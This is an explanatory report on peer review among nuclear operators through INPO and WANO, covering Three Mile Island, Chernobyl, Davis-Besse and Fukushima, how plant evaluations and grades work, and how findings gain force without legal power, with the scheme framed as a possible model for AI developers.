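# Peer review among nuclear operators: INPO, WANO, the Davis-Besse corrosion and the case for copying the scheme in AI

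## Why nuclear operators began reviewing each other

In peer review among nuclear operators, companies that run nuclear power plants send experienced staff to examine one another's plants and report in confidence on the weaknesses they find. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) organises the reviews and grades each plant. The operators founded INPO in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and they still pay for it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed in response to the Chernobyl accident, has promoted the same practice worldwide since 1989. Peer review is highly regarded in the industry, but it has failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years, and the plant's staff, INPO's reviewers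 and the government's inspectors had all missed it. Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) see the scheme as a model that competing AI developers might copy.

### How a pressurised water reactor works

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the pressurised water reactors at both Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. In this type of reactor, the uranium fuel sits in a tall steel vessel full of water. The fuel heats the water to roughly 300 degrees Celsius, and a pressure of about 150 atmospheres keeps it from boiling. Pumps drive this water, the coolant, through steam generators, where it heats a second, separate loop of water through the walls of thin tubes. The water in the second loop boils, and the steam turns the turbine. If water stops flowing in the second loop, the steam generators can't keep removing heat from the first.

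The pressuriser, a tank on the first loop, regulates the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. Its relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again when the pressure drops. If it sticks open, operators can shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

Control rods and the boron in boric acid, which is dissolved in the coolant, regulate the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Operators can make small adjustments by changing the acid's concentration. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still needs cooling afterwards, because radioactive products in it keep giving off heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's previous output. Without water to carry that heat away, the fuel melts.

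The vessel head is the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, which workers lift off to refuel. The control rod drives pass through it in tubes called nozzles. A thin layer of stainless steel protects the inside of the vessel and its head from the coolant, but the outside of the head is bare carbon steel. Coolant that leaks from a cracked nozzle evaporates there and leaves boric acid deposits, which can corrode carbon steel quickly when they are wet. The containment building, a sealed structure of steel and concrete, surrounds the vessel and the rest of the first loop and should hold in the radioactivity if everything inside it fails.

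### Three Mile Island and the warning from Davis-Besse

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied the second loop stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Within eight seconds, pressure in the first loop rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically, all as designed. Then the valve stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only whether the valve's solenoid had power. Steam escaping from the top of the pressuriser made the water level in it rise even as the reactor lost coolant. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they turned off the emergency cooling pumps. More than two hours passed before someone who had just come on shift noticed high temperatures downstream of the valve and shut the block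 valve. Roughly half the fuel melted, but little radioactivity escaped. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012), a survey of what the industry took from its accidents, reports that local residents received no detectable dose above background.

Much the same fault had occurred eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse. On September 24, 1977, when the reactor was about half a year old, a spurious signal in the feedwater controls caused pressure to rise. The relief valve opened and failed to close because a relay was missing from its control circuit. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, gives a first-hand account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* of an event that began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident would. His crew worked out what was wrong after about twenty minutes and shut the block valve. The reactor had been running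 at low power, and the fuel was not damaged.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the 1979 accident. The commission traced what had happened to the lesson from Ohio. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The commission wrote that the warning "fell between the cracks" and concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before March 1979, and the company had not told its customers. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, raised a similar concern with Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to the utilities that ran its reactors.

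A warning might not have helped even if it had arrived. At Three Mile Island, the technical analysts who sorted reports from other plants had no nuclear background and had not been told how to sort them. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the person in the training department who was supposed to review them, and that person often had no time to do so for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The commission found a similar breakdown in communication at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government's nuclear safety regulator.

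### The founding of INPO

Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book on the industry's transformation, sorted the Kemeny Commission's recommendations into four themes, which Blandford and May also use. Two follow from the story above. Plants had to learn from each other's experience, and their staff had to become more professional. A third concerned utility executives, who had treated a nuclear plant much like a coal-fired one, watching its output and leaving its daily operation to others in the company.

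The NRC already had an enormous body of detailed requirements, and operators had come to believe that a plant that met them all must be safe. More rules would not change that belief and might strengthen it. The commission therefore wanted the industry to set and police its own standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures. According to INPO's *our history*, the institute took on that task when it was formally established in response to the recommendations in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident.

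The utilities paid for INPO and hired Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral, as its first chief executive. He had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and had served under Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the American nuclear fleet. The nuclear navy had an excellent safety record, and commercial operators hoped to learn from it. Blandford and May see the navy's influence in INPO's emphasis on self-assessment and on corrective action programmes, in which a plant records its faults and tracks what it does about them.

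One of INPO's early projects aimed to keep warnings from being lost. US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, far more than a single utility could review. INPO set up a central service, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, to collect and screen reports from American and foreign plants, and the NRC had reviewed the programme by about 1982. Central screening solves only part of the problem Kemeny's investigators described, because each plant still has to judge whether a report applies to it and make changes in response.

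INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with the executive who leads INPO's dealings with the plants. Utilities still pay for its services, and their chief executives sit on its board, so the people who oversee INPO run the companies it reviews. Membership is voluntary, but INPO, which counts 22 members, says every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously.

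### Chernobyl and WANO

In April 1986 a test at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ended in a power surge and an explosion that threw large amounts of radioactive material into the air. Western operators had reason to think such an accident could not happen at their plants. The Soviet reactor became more reactive under some conditions as its cooling water boiled, and it lacked a containment building like those around Western reactors.

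The events that led to the Chernobyl accident were more familiar than the reactor's design. An event at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had pointed to design problems. In 1983, observations at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. International investigators later concluded that nobody had reviewed this information properly and that the designers, operators and regulators who received it had essentially ignored it. According to INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), many of the weaknesses that contributed to Three Mile Island also contributed to Chernobyl.

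Chernobyl also showed that an accident in one country could damage the prospects of nuclear power everywhere else. On May 15, 1989, about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow and signed the charter of WANO. The hosts were Walter Marshall, chairman of Britain's largest electricity company, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy. Blandford and May describe the idea as a "global INPO".

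WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, but did not require its members to accept reviews until 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. In 2012, Blandford and May still thought that WANO had no real authority and mostly shared information. That seems a little harsh given how widespread reviews were by then, though a duty to receive reviewers is much weaker than a duty to act on their advice.

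WANO now has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors between them, according to INPO. It works through regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo and is setting up a fifth in Shanghai. INPO and the Atlanta centre together cover plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that several utilities have moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one because of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

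### Inspection, audit and peer review

Inspections, audits and peer reviews tend to catch different faults. An inspector checks whether a plant complies with legal rules, and a breach can lead to a fine or an order to shut down. An auditor compares a plant's records and practices with a written standard, which the company may have chosen for itself. Peer reviewers do similar jobs at other plants to the people they review, and they judge what they see against the best practice in the industry. A plant can pass an inspection and an audit and still fall short of that practice.

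The Kemeny Commission found that Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, had a quality assurance plan that met the NRC's requirements. But those requirements covered only equipment classed as "safety-related", which included neither the relief valve nor the water filters that probably set off the accident, so an inspector would have had nothing to object to on this point. Comparing the company's conduct with its own plan, as an auditor does, revealed other problems. The plan called for more inspections than the company had inspectors to carry out, and the company was buying safety-related equipment without quality controls.

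A visitor from a well-run plant would probably have noticed other problems within an hour. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Boron stalactites more than a foot long hung from the valves in the Unit 1 containment building.

In practice, peer review overlaps with auditing. INPO's reviewers work from written objectives and criteria, as auditors do, and their teams include INPO's own staff as well as people from other operators. Peer review differs mainly in that its standard rises as the best plants improve and that its reviewers have done the job themselves.

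### What the regulator does and what it leaves to INPO

The NRC licenses plants, writes the rules and enforces them. Its resident inspectors work permanently at the plants, and it sends specialists for particular inspections. INPO has no such legal powers. Place told Gallier that INPO's purpose is to push performance beyond what law and regulation require. INPO also looks into matters that the NRC usually doesn't, such as the performance of a utility's corporate office.

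INPO's reviewers also seem to go deeper than the NRC's. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has a stake in the comparison, because the NRC plans to reduce its inspections at power plants and he has defended such changes by pointing to the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

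A written agreement governs relations between the two bodies. The 2010 version, on file at the NRC, covers coordination on operating experience, inspections and evaluations, training, incident investigations, and construction. Cowdrey's *Summary of the 2021 Annual Coordination Meeting on Nuclear Training Topics* dates a newer version to December 2020. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the country submits under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety.

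INPO does part of the regulator's job in one area, staff training. An NRC regulation, the training rule, governs how plants train their staff, and decades ago the industry took on accrediting the training programmes through INPO. Accreditation comes up for renewal every six years. A team from INPO visits the plant, and a panel of five then decides whether to renew. The panel is drawn from the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which has 16 to 24 members, including some NRC nominees. Three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC reviews the process every year and sends observers. Between May 2021 and May 2022, INPO teams made 22 visits and the board held 22 remote sittings, most of which NRC observers attended. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in this way "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak".

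Accreditation therefore has two safeguards that INPO's governing board of utility executives does not provide. Most members of the panel that decides are outsiders, and a regulator is present. Plant evaluations depend much more on operators' willingness to take part, which is now less certain among newcomers. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, announced in July that INPO had accepted it as a member, making it the first advanced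 reactor company to join.

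## How a plant evaluation is carried out

A review team visits each American nuclear plant about every two years. In 2007 most of these visits were INPO's own plant evaluations, and a WANO peer review replaced one of them roughly every six years. Now a WANO peer review takes place every four years, and a smaller INPO team visits halfway between reviews. INPO organises both at US plants, and the method is much the same.

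INPO has publicly described the procedure at least twice, in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and in a January 2025 text included in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The evaluations are confidential, but the NRC (2020) lists more than a dozen from 1981 to 1983 among the documents it released after a freedom of information request, and a few others are in its public files.

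### Preparation

The work starts long before the team arrives, with data on operation and equipment that plants send INPO every month. Since 2014, INPO's staff have monitored these data continuously for early signs of decline. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants. Twice a quarter the leaders review the results together, and each US plant receives a summary of how INPO sees its performance. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said at a conference session in March 2026 that INPO's view of a plant is "not a view every couple of years any longer" (NRC transcript, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

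The team uses the data to decide where to look, and INPO also uses them to decide how many people to send on the visits between WANO reviews. Some reviewers come early to watch a refuelling outage or another busy period, when staff must divide their attention among hundreds of jobs and weak planning is easier to see.

The plant knows when the team is coming, so it can tidy up beforehand. A surprise visit would give a better picture of an ordinary day, but reviewers would find it harder to arrange simulator sessions or interview the people they needed, and staff might start to treat them as inspectors. A plant can't undo two years of equipment failures in a fortnight, so reviewers have good reason to read the data first. However, the plants supply most of that data themselves. In the United States, the NRC's resident inspectors partly make up for the lack of surprise.

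### The team

A plant evaluation in 2007 took 15 to 20 people, and a WANO peer review typically takes 18 to 25. INPO's employees work alongside reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities, with a senior industry executive as adviser. The team also includes a "host peer" from the company under review, who can explain how things are done there. The visits between WANO reviews can be much smaller, with a core team of four: the monitoring leader, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one host peer. INPO adds people if the plant's performance warrants it.

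INPO uses both professional assessors and peers borrowed from the industry. Professional assessors see many plants, apply the standard more evenly and don't have to worry that the people they criticise will review their own plant next year. Peers are more likely to know how the job is done now, and they take ideas back to their own plants. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), Mike Wallace, a former utility executive, counts both INPO's experienced staff and the peers among the reasons for its success. The two groups overlap, since about a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

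Everyone on a team that mixes the two may still share the industry's assumptions. A reviewer who has seen the same minor leak at three other plants may stop thinking of it as a problem.

### Performance objectives

Reviewers compare the plant with INPO's performance objectives and criteria. Each objective describes a condition that a well-run plant should achieve, usually in a sentence or so, and the criteria beneath it list what reviewers expect to see. The current set, which INPO and WANO published jointly, covers 15 areas. Some are departments, such as maintenance or chemistry, while others, such as learning from mistakes, span departments. The industry helps write the standards, but "INPO decides", according to Wallace.

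INPO makes the objectives difficult to meet consistently. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, observed an INPO evaluation at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. At the NRC conference, he told Willard that INPO had sometimes noticed a trend in performance before the NRC could, at plants that met every requirement. He gave no examples, and he was sharing a stage with INPO's chief executive, but the claim is plausible because a plant can get worse for some time before it breaks a rule.

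A standard of excellence is harder to enforce than a legal requirement. Two inspectors should agree on whether a plant meets a legal requirement, because it sets a threshold, but whether managers set high enough expectations is a matter of judgement. A plant can dispute that judgement more easily, and a regulator could hardly fine the plant on that basis.

### Two weeks on site

INPO's *Evaluation of H. B. Robinson Nuclear Plant* (1981) illustrates the work. The team spent two weeks at the South Carolina plant, from February 23 to March 6. It watched work, read plant documents and spoke to people at every level, from the company's chief operating officer to records clerks and the operators who worked outside the control room.

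Much of what the reviewers checked was ordinary, such as whether control room logs were accurate and whether each shift told the next what it needed to know. They also examined how the plant used the tags that workers hang on valves and switches to keep anyone from operating equipment under repair. A senior operator was supposed to approve taking safety equipment out of service, and a second person was supposed to check the tags.

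Reviewers watch crews handle simulated emergencies in a replica of the control room, since they can't wait for a real one. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, an INPO team evaluated operating crews this way and then briefed the plant's senior leaders and its operations and training staff. The plant's own account, *No new Areas of Concern*, appeared on the website of the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators. "Area of Concern" is INPO's newer name for a finding. Simulator sessions test skills that reviewers rarely see in ordinary work, though a crew that knows it is being graded will be unusually alert.

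### How an observation becomes a finding

One badly kept log may only mean that someone had a bad day, so reviewers have to decide whether several observations point to the same weakness, and whether that weakness keeps the plant from meeting an objective. They also have to make sure their facts are right. INPO set aside separate time for these steps in a pilot at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. According to USA's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019), the full team spent the first week at the plant and the second in Atlanta, reviewing material and starting the report. A smaller group returned to the plant in the third week to validate the findings.

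A 1981 evaluation of the Cooper plant in Nebraska, on file at the NRC, shows the form a finding took. One objective called for a clearly defined training organisation with qualified staff who could carry out all their training tasks. In finding TQ.1-1 (training and qualification, objective 1, finding 1), INPO wrote that the training staff was "not of sufficient size to fully meet all assigned responsibilities". It recommended that the plant examine the training programmes it had to run and work out how many people they required.

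INPO identified the gap at Cooper and left the plant to work out the remedy, including how many trainers to hire. An inspector would probably have needed a rule setting a minimum number of trainers, and a plant could have met that minimum while its trainers fell further behind. INPO's approach makes use of the plant's knowledge of its own affairs, but it also lets a reluctant manager do too little.

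Reviewers could also go beyond the written criteria. At Robinson, INPO used a separate label, Category II, for findings about practices that the industry generally accepted as desirable but that its procedures didn't yet cover.

### The closing meeting and the grade

At the end of a visit, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive, along with some comments that don't appear in the written report. INPO encourages reviewers to mention impressions they can't fully document, for example that a department has grown complacent. It admits that such comments are subjective and often intuitive, but hopes they will help a utility deal with a problem before it affects the plant.

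The chief executive also learns the plant's INPO grade, which the earliest evaluations did not include. In 1981, INPO concluded that Robinson was "being safely operated". That conclusion can't have helped an executive who wanted to know whether the plant was among the best or had only just passed. At a workshop in 1983, INPO gave chief executives indicators for their plants, including an assessment of overall performance. The board then decided that INPO should make such an assessment after every evaluation and share it privately at the closing meeting, and the assessment later became a number.

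INPO's scale runs from 1 to 5, according to its own accounts of 2007 and January 2025. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced. Some descriptions give the scale as 1 to 4, probably because INPO hardly ever gives a 5. As of 2007, it had not given one for more than a decade.

INPO associates grades 1 and 2 with strong leadership, self-criticism and exceptionally reliable equipment. At a plant with a 3 or a 4, leaders may not set high standards, equipment problems may be widespread and staff may lack basic knowledge in several areas. INPO wrote in 2007 that the number of plants with a 1 or a 2 had stayed fairly constant even though its expectations had risen substantially. A plant therefore had to perform better to earn a 2 in 2007 than in the 1980s, and one that didn't improve would tend to get a worse grade over time.

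Executives wanted INPO to give a grade as well as findings so they could see how their plants compared with the standard, and a single number is hard for a chief executive to misread. The grade also affects insurance and how closely INPO watches the plant afterwards. But the grade can obscure a serious weakness if the plant does well elsewhere, and managers can argue about the grade instead of the weakness.

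### The plant's response

The plant has to answer each finding with a plan. At the Robinson plant, INPO discussed the company's responses with the company's management on May 19, ten weeks after the team had left, and printed them in the final report in July. INPO asked the company to notify it in writing as the main target dates were met. The Cooper plant promised a progress report within six months and invited INPO to judge whether the plant's measures were working.

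The follow-up can last for years, as correspondence about Three Mile Island shows. While Unit 1, the undamaged reactor, was still waiting for permission to restart, one of the operator's lawyers sent the NRC a copy of the operator's latest letter to INPO (Bauser, 1984, *Notice to the Commission, Appeal Board, Licensing Board and Parties*). INPO had asked what the plant had done about its May 1983 evaluation. Sixteen months after that evaluation, the operator listed 16 of 33 items as complete. It reported some news on ten others, and the remaining seven had hardly changed since its previous update in March. Four of the 33 items dated back to an evaluation in 1981.

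In one finding, INPO reported that about 30 per cent of pocket dosimeters, the small instruments that workers carry to read their radiation dose, had failed a performance test. The plant checked 579 calibration records and counted 87 failures, or 15 per cent. It said INPO's figure was higher because the sample was small and included instruments that had already failed once and been reconditioned. An internal memorandum added that a survey of thirteen other users had found a failure rate above 20 per cent.

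The complaint about the sample was fair, and it shows why reviewers should check their facts with the plant before they write them up. The comparison with other users was weaker. It might have satisfied an inspector, but INPO's standard was the best practice in the industry, and a failure rate of 15 per cent does not meet that standard just because others do worse. The plant did tighten its procedures by investigating whenever two kinds of dosimeter disagreed by more than 25 per cent, a stricter limit than before.

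INPO now expects its members to address every finding, and later evaluation teams check whether the fixes worked. INPO also counts how often a new finding resembles one from the previous evaluation. A repeated finding suggests that the plant treated a symptom rather than the cause, or only completed the paperwork.

### Event reports

A plant evaluation helps one plant at a time. When something goes wrong that could happen elsewhere, INPO sends a report to every plant. In the early 1980s its analysts worked mainly from the event reports that plants had to file with the NRC, and they contacted the utility if a report had too little detail to judge. By 2007 US plants were submitting more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 each. The most urgent must now reach INPO within six working days of discovery, and the routine ones within 90 days.

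INPO screens the entries and publishes the ones with wider lessons as INPO event reports, at four levels:

| Level | Content | What plants must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critical issue or a worsening trend | Carry them out |
| 2 | Recommendations on a broader area of concern that affects safety or reliability | Carry them out |
| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act as appropriate |
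| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act as appropriate |

Recommendations in the top two levels of INPO reports become part of the standard that evaluation teams apply. In 2019, for example, INPO used a Level 2 report to set a new standard for preventing debris from damaging fuel. INPO's older Significant Operating Experience Reports also contained recommendations that plants had to act on. INPO issued one of these reports about the Davis-Besse corrosion in 2002.

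Evaluation teams check how a plant has responded to these reports, and that check matters more than the number of reports. At Three Mile Island, such reports had gone unread for months. A manager who leaves one unread today knows that a team will ask about it. INPO gives an example from around 2007, when reviewers checking a plant's response to one report found a transformer fault that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. The plant had evidently missed the fault in its own response.

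### WANO's reviews

WANO's procedure is close to INPO's, partly because INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. In 2007 the main difference at an American plant was that WANO's team included reviewers from abroad. A reviewer used to other habits and regulators may question a practice that Americans take for granted. WANO teams have also had to work across languages and very different reactor designs, which presumably makes it harder to apply one standard evenly. The joint performance objectives are meant to help with this.

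The two systems have since become more alike. In 2019, INPO extended its continuous monitoring to the plants outside the United States that belong to the Atlanta centre. These plants receive a summary once a quarter, half as often as American plants. They have also volunteered to follow INPO's policy of grading plants from 1 to 5.

Both organisations also review head offices, because these often make the decisions about budgets and senior staff. INPO reviews them every six years and checks on progress about halfway between reviews. In 2007 a utility with a single plant had such a review only if it asked for one or INPO thought it necessary.

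### Scope and the Fukushima accident

The scope of these reviews has mattered more than any other choice in their design. For three decades they dealt mainly with how people ran and maintained a plant. The Robinson evaluation left out emergency preparedness. In 2007 INPO listed six main areas: operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry and training. Reviewers also looked at subjects such as safety culture and configuration management, which means keeping the plant and its paperwork consistent with the approved design. They did not separately review whether the design could withstand a large flood or what the staff would do once fuel had started to melt.

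There were sensible reasons for this. Operators know most about operating, and a visiting maintenance manager has no special insight into earthquakes or floods. Regulators approve a plant's design before it is built, and changing it afterwards can be extremely expensive. But Blandford and May suggest another reason. They found that, after accidents, the industry more often made changes that also made operations more efficient, such as better procedures. It was slower to spend money upfront on protection against an uncertain disaster such as flooding.

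On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The operating reactors shut down as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, which had been built to withstand a wave of less than 6 metres. It flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without power to run the cooling systems, three reactors melted down.

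By 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant, including Fukushima Daiichi, which was operated by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). WANO's reports are confidential, but if its reviewers covered the same ground as those in the United States, they would have examined how TEPCO trained its operators and maintained its pumps. They would have had little reason to ask how high a wave the plant could survive. Blandford and May conclude that failures of siting, design and response greatly increased the severity of the accident. A team could have given TEPCO good marks for daily operation without closely examining any of these three areas.

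A wider scope might not have prevented the accident, but it would have given reviewers a reason to ask about flooding. They could have found that TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, and that the company had not acted on the result. A storm had flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, so French reviewers knew that flooding could damage safety equipment. But the team would have had to challenge a design that the Japanese regulator accepted, and TEPCO would then have had to spend a great deal of money on the advice of reviewers who had no power over it.

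In October 2011, WANO's members agreed in Shenzhen, China, to hold peer reviews every four years, with a follow-up in between. They also extended WANO's work to emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. WANO also introduced an overall assessment of each plant, as INPO had done since the 1980s.

INPO's later accounts show the effect on scope. By January 2025 the main areas of a WANO peer review had grown from six to nine, with emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety added. Teams watch emergency drills where they can. In 2024, thirteen years after the tsunami, INPO published a standard on resilience to external events such as extreme weather. Design still has no area of its own. Judging by this list, reviewers now pay much more attention to how a plant would respond to a disaster, but only somewhat more to whether it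 was built to withstand one.

Correcting a design is cheaper before the reactor starts. New plants can receive a pre-startup review from WANO and a similar mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) gives operators practical guidance on both, with the stated aim of a safe start-up and safe initial operation. By the time a review team arrives, the site has been chosen and most of the concrete has been poured.

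## How findings carry weight without legal force

INPO can't fine a plant or order it to shut down, so a chief executive who dislikes a finding could largely ignore it. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that not all members had responded to findings during INPO's first five years. His testimony is an annex to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper on worker safety. INPO asked a group of senior executives under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, to review its work. They recommended blunter reports and a numerical grade for each plant. Ellis said these changes had allowed INPO to "demand more accountability".

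### The shared-fate argument

The best-known explanation of why utilities put up with this is in Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees argues that an accident at any plant harms every company that operates one, so each operator gains when the others run their plants safely and has a reason to press them to do so. The pressure works because chief executives don't want to be shamed in front of their peers.

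There is good evidence that accidents harm companies that had nothing to do with them. In the spring of 1979, other reactors of Babcock & Wilcox's design shut down temporarily to make changes the NRC wanted after Three Mile Island. By May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had stopped, including those of TEPCO's competitors. The long-term damage in the United States is harder to judge. Ellis told the commission that utilities cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors after Three Mile Island, but cancellations had begun several years earlier, when electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose.

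US law also makes operators share the cost of an accident directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must buy insurance against claims from the public, now $500 million for each site. If claims exceed that, every operator of a large reactor has to contribute to the rest, no matter whose reactor failed. Congress added these contributions, called retrospective premiums, in 1975. An operator now owes at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and pays no more than about $25 million of that a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the total available is about $15 billion.

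Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". He argues that the utilities founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other. This is doubtful as the main explanation, because the limit in 1979 was only $5 million per reactor and Congress didn't raise it to $63 million until 1988. No accident has ever triggered the payments, since ordinary insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island. Utilities probably worried more about what regulators and the public would do after a second accident.

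### Free-riding

Shared harm also gives each operator a reason to let the others pay for preventing it. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner D and each of the other n − 1 operators a smaller amount d. A precaution that costs c would reduce the probability of an accident by p. The owner gains from the precaution if c is less than pD, but the industry as a whole gains if c is less than p(D + (n − 1)d).

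For example, suppose D is $2 billion, d is $100 million, n is 50 and p is one in a thousand. The owner would spend up to $2 million on the precaution, while the industry as a whole would want it to spend up to $6.9 million. The other 49 companies have good reason to complain if the owner stops at $2 million, but the owner has no financial reason to spend more. Each of the 49 would also rather leave the complaining to another company, to avoid offending a colleague who may soon review its plant.

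INPO addresses the second problem by using all its members' dues to pay a staff whose job is to criticize them. In a description of itself on file at the NRC, INPO says it is unusual for an industry to oversee such a body while giving it "ample authority to bring pressure for change". The utility executives on INPO's board could undermine the staff by protecting their friends, but Rees found that they rarely overruled the staff, according to Stoneturn Consultants.

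Cooperation was also easier because most utilities had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a company lost no customers by helping the one in the next state. Owners also already have a lot to lose from poor operation. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram, or rapid reactor shutdown, costs a plant roughly $10 million.

A shared reputation is not enough to prevent free-riding. In 1997 Neil Gunningham and Rees compared INPO with Responsible Care, a programme the chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. INPO has had more ways to punish a member.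 In a later presentation, Ellis listed tough language in reports, follow-up visits, industry pressure and insurance rates.

### The chief executives' meeting

INPO first gives plants with poor grades extra attention by returning to them sooner. It also sorts all plants into four categories of continuous monitoring. Place told Gallier that just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category that needs the least INPO involvement, and that the goal was 90 per cent by 2030.

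Once a year, all the chief executives attend a closed conference where INPO discusses their plants' grades. Stoneturn Consultants, drawing on Rees, write that INPO announces "winners and losers" there and call the method "management by embarrassment". According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, attendance is mandatory, and executives with poorly performing plants must explain to the others what went wrong and how they plan to fix it.

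Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. That is a marked change from the attitude of the executives whom the Kemeny Commission had criticised for treating a nuclear plant like any other. Morris also said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

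Morris and his colleagues spoke while the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling was considering INPO as a model for the oil industry, and they had strong reasons to praise INPO. The commission was evidently persuaded, and wrote that chief executives collectively "can apply pressure on their peers". But shame works only on an executive who accepts the criticism. One who thinks the reviewers are wrong, or that the plant's workers are at fault, may just be annoyed.

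### Letters to the board

When a chief executive doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's directors, who can dismiss him. A letter to the board also makes it hard for directors to say later that nobody had warned them. Ellis told the commission about one company whose board had changed its executive leadership after INPO's concerns escalated. He also said that several times in its first 15 years, INPO had pressed operators to shut down a plant, or delay starting it, until they had fixed a specific safety problem, and that INPO's own board had supported it each time.

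### Insurance

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the operators it covers. It pays for damage to the plants, while the Price-Anderson system covers harm to the public. According to Ellis, NEIL insures only INPO members and considers INPO grades when setting premiums.

Insurance can make an owner less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article mainly about AI developers, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to control the risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can, for example, monitor its customers, charge the riskier ones more or refuse to cover them. NEIL relies on INPO's reviewers for much of the information this requires. In 1984 NEIL made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insuring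 the utility Philadelphia Electric, which then told INPO to send NEIL a copy of each report.

Ellis didn't say how much a poor grade adds to the premium. The increase is probably small compared with the cost of a long shutdown, so the requirement to belong to INPO is likely to matter more. The NRC requires operators to insure their plants against accident damage or show equivalent protection, and a company that left INPO would have trouble doing either. NEIL can also contest a claim, as it did with the owner of Davis-Besse after 2002.

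### Suspension and the regulator

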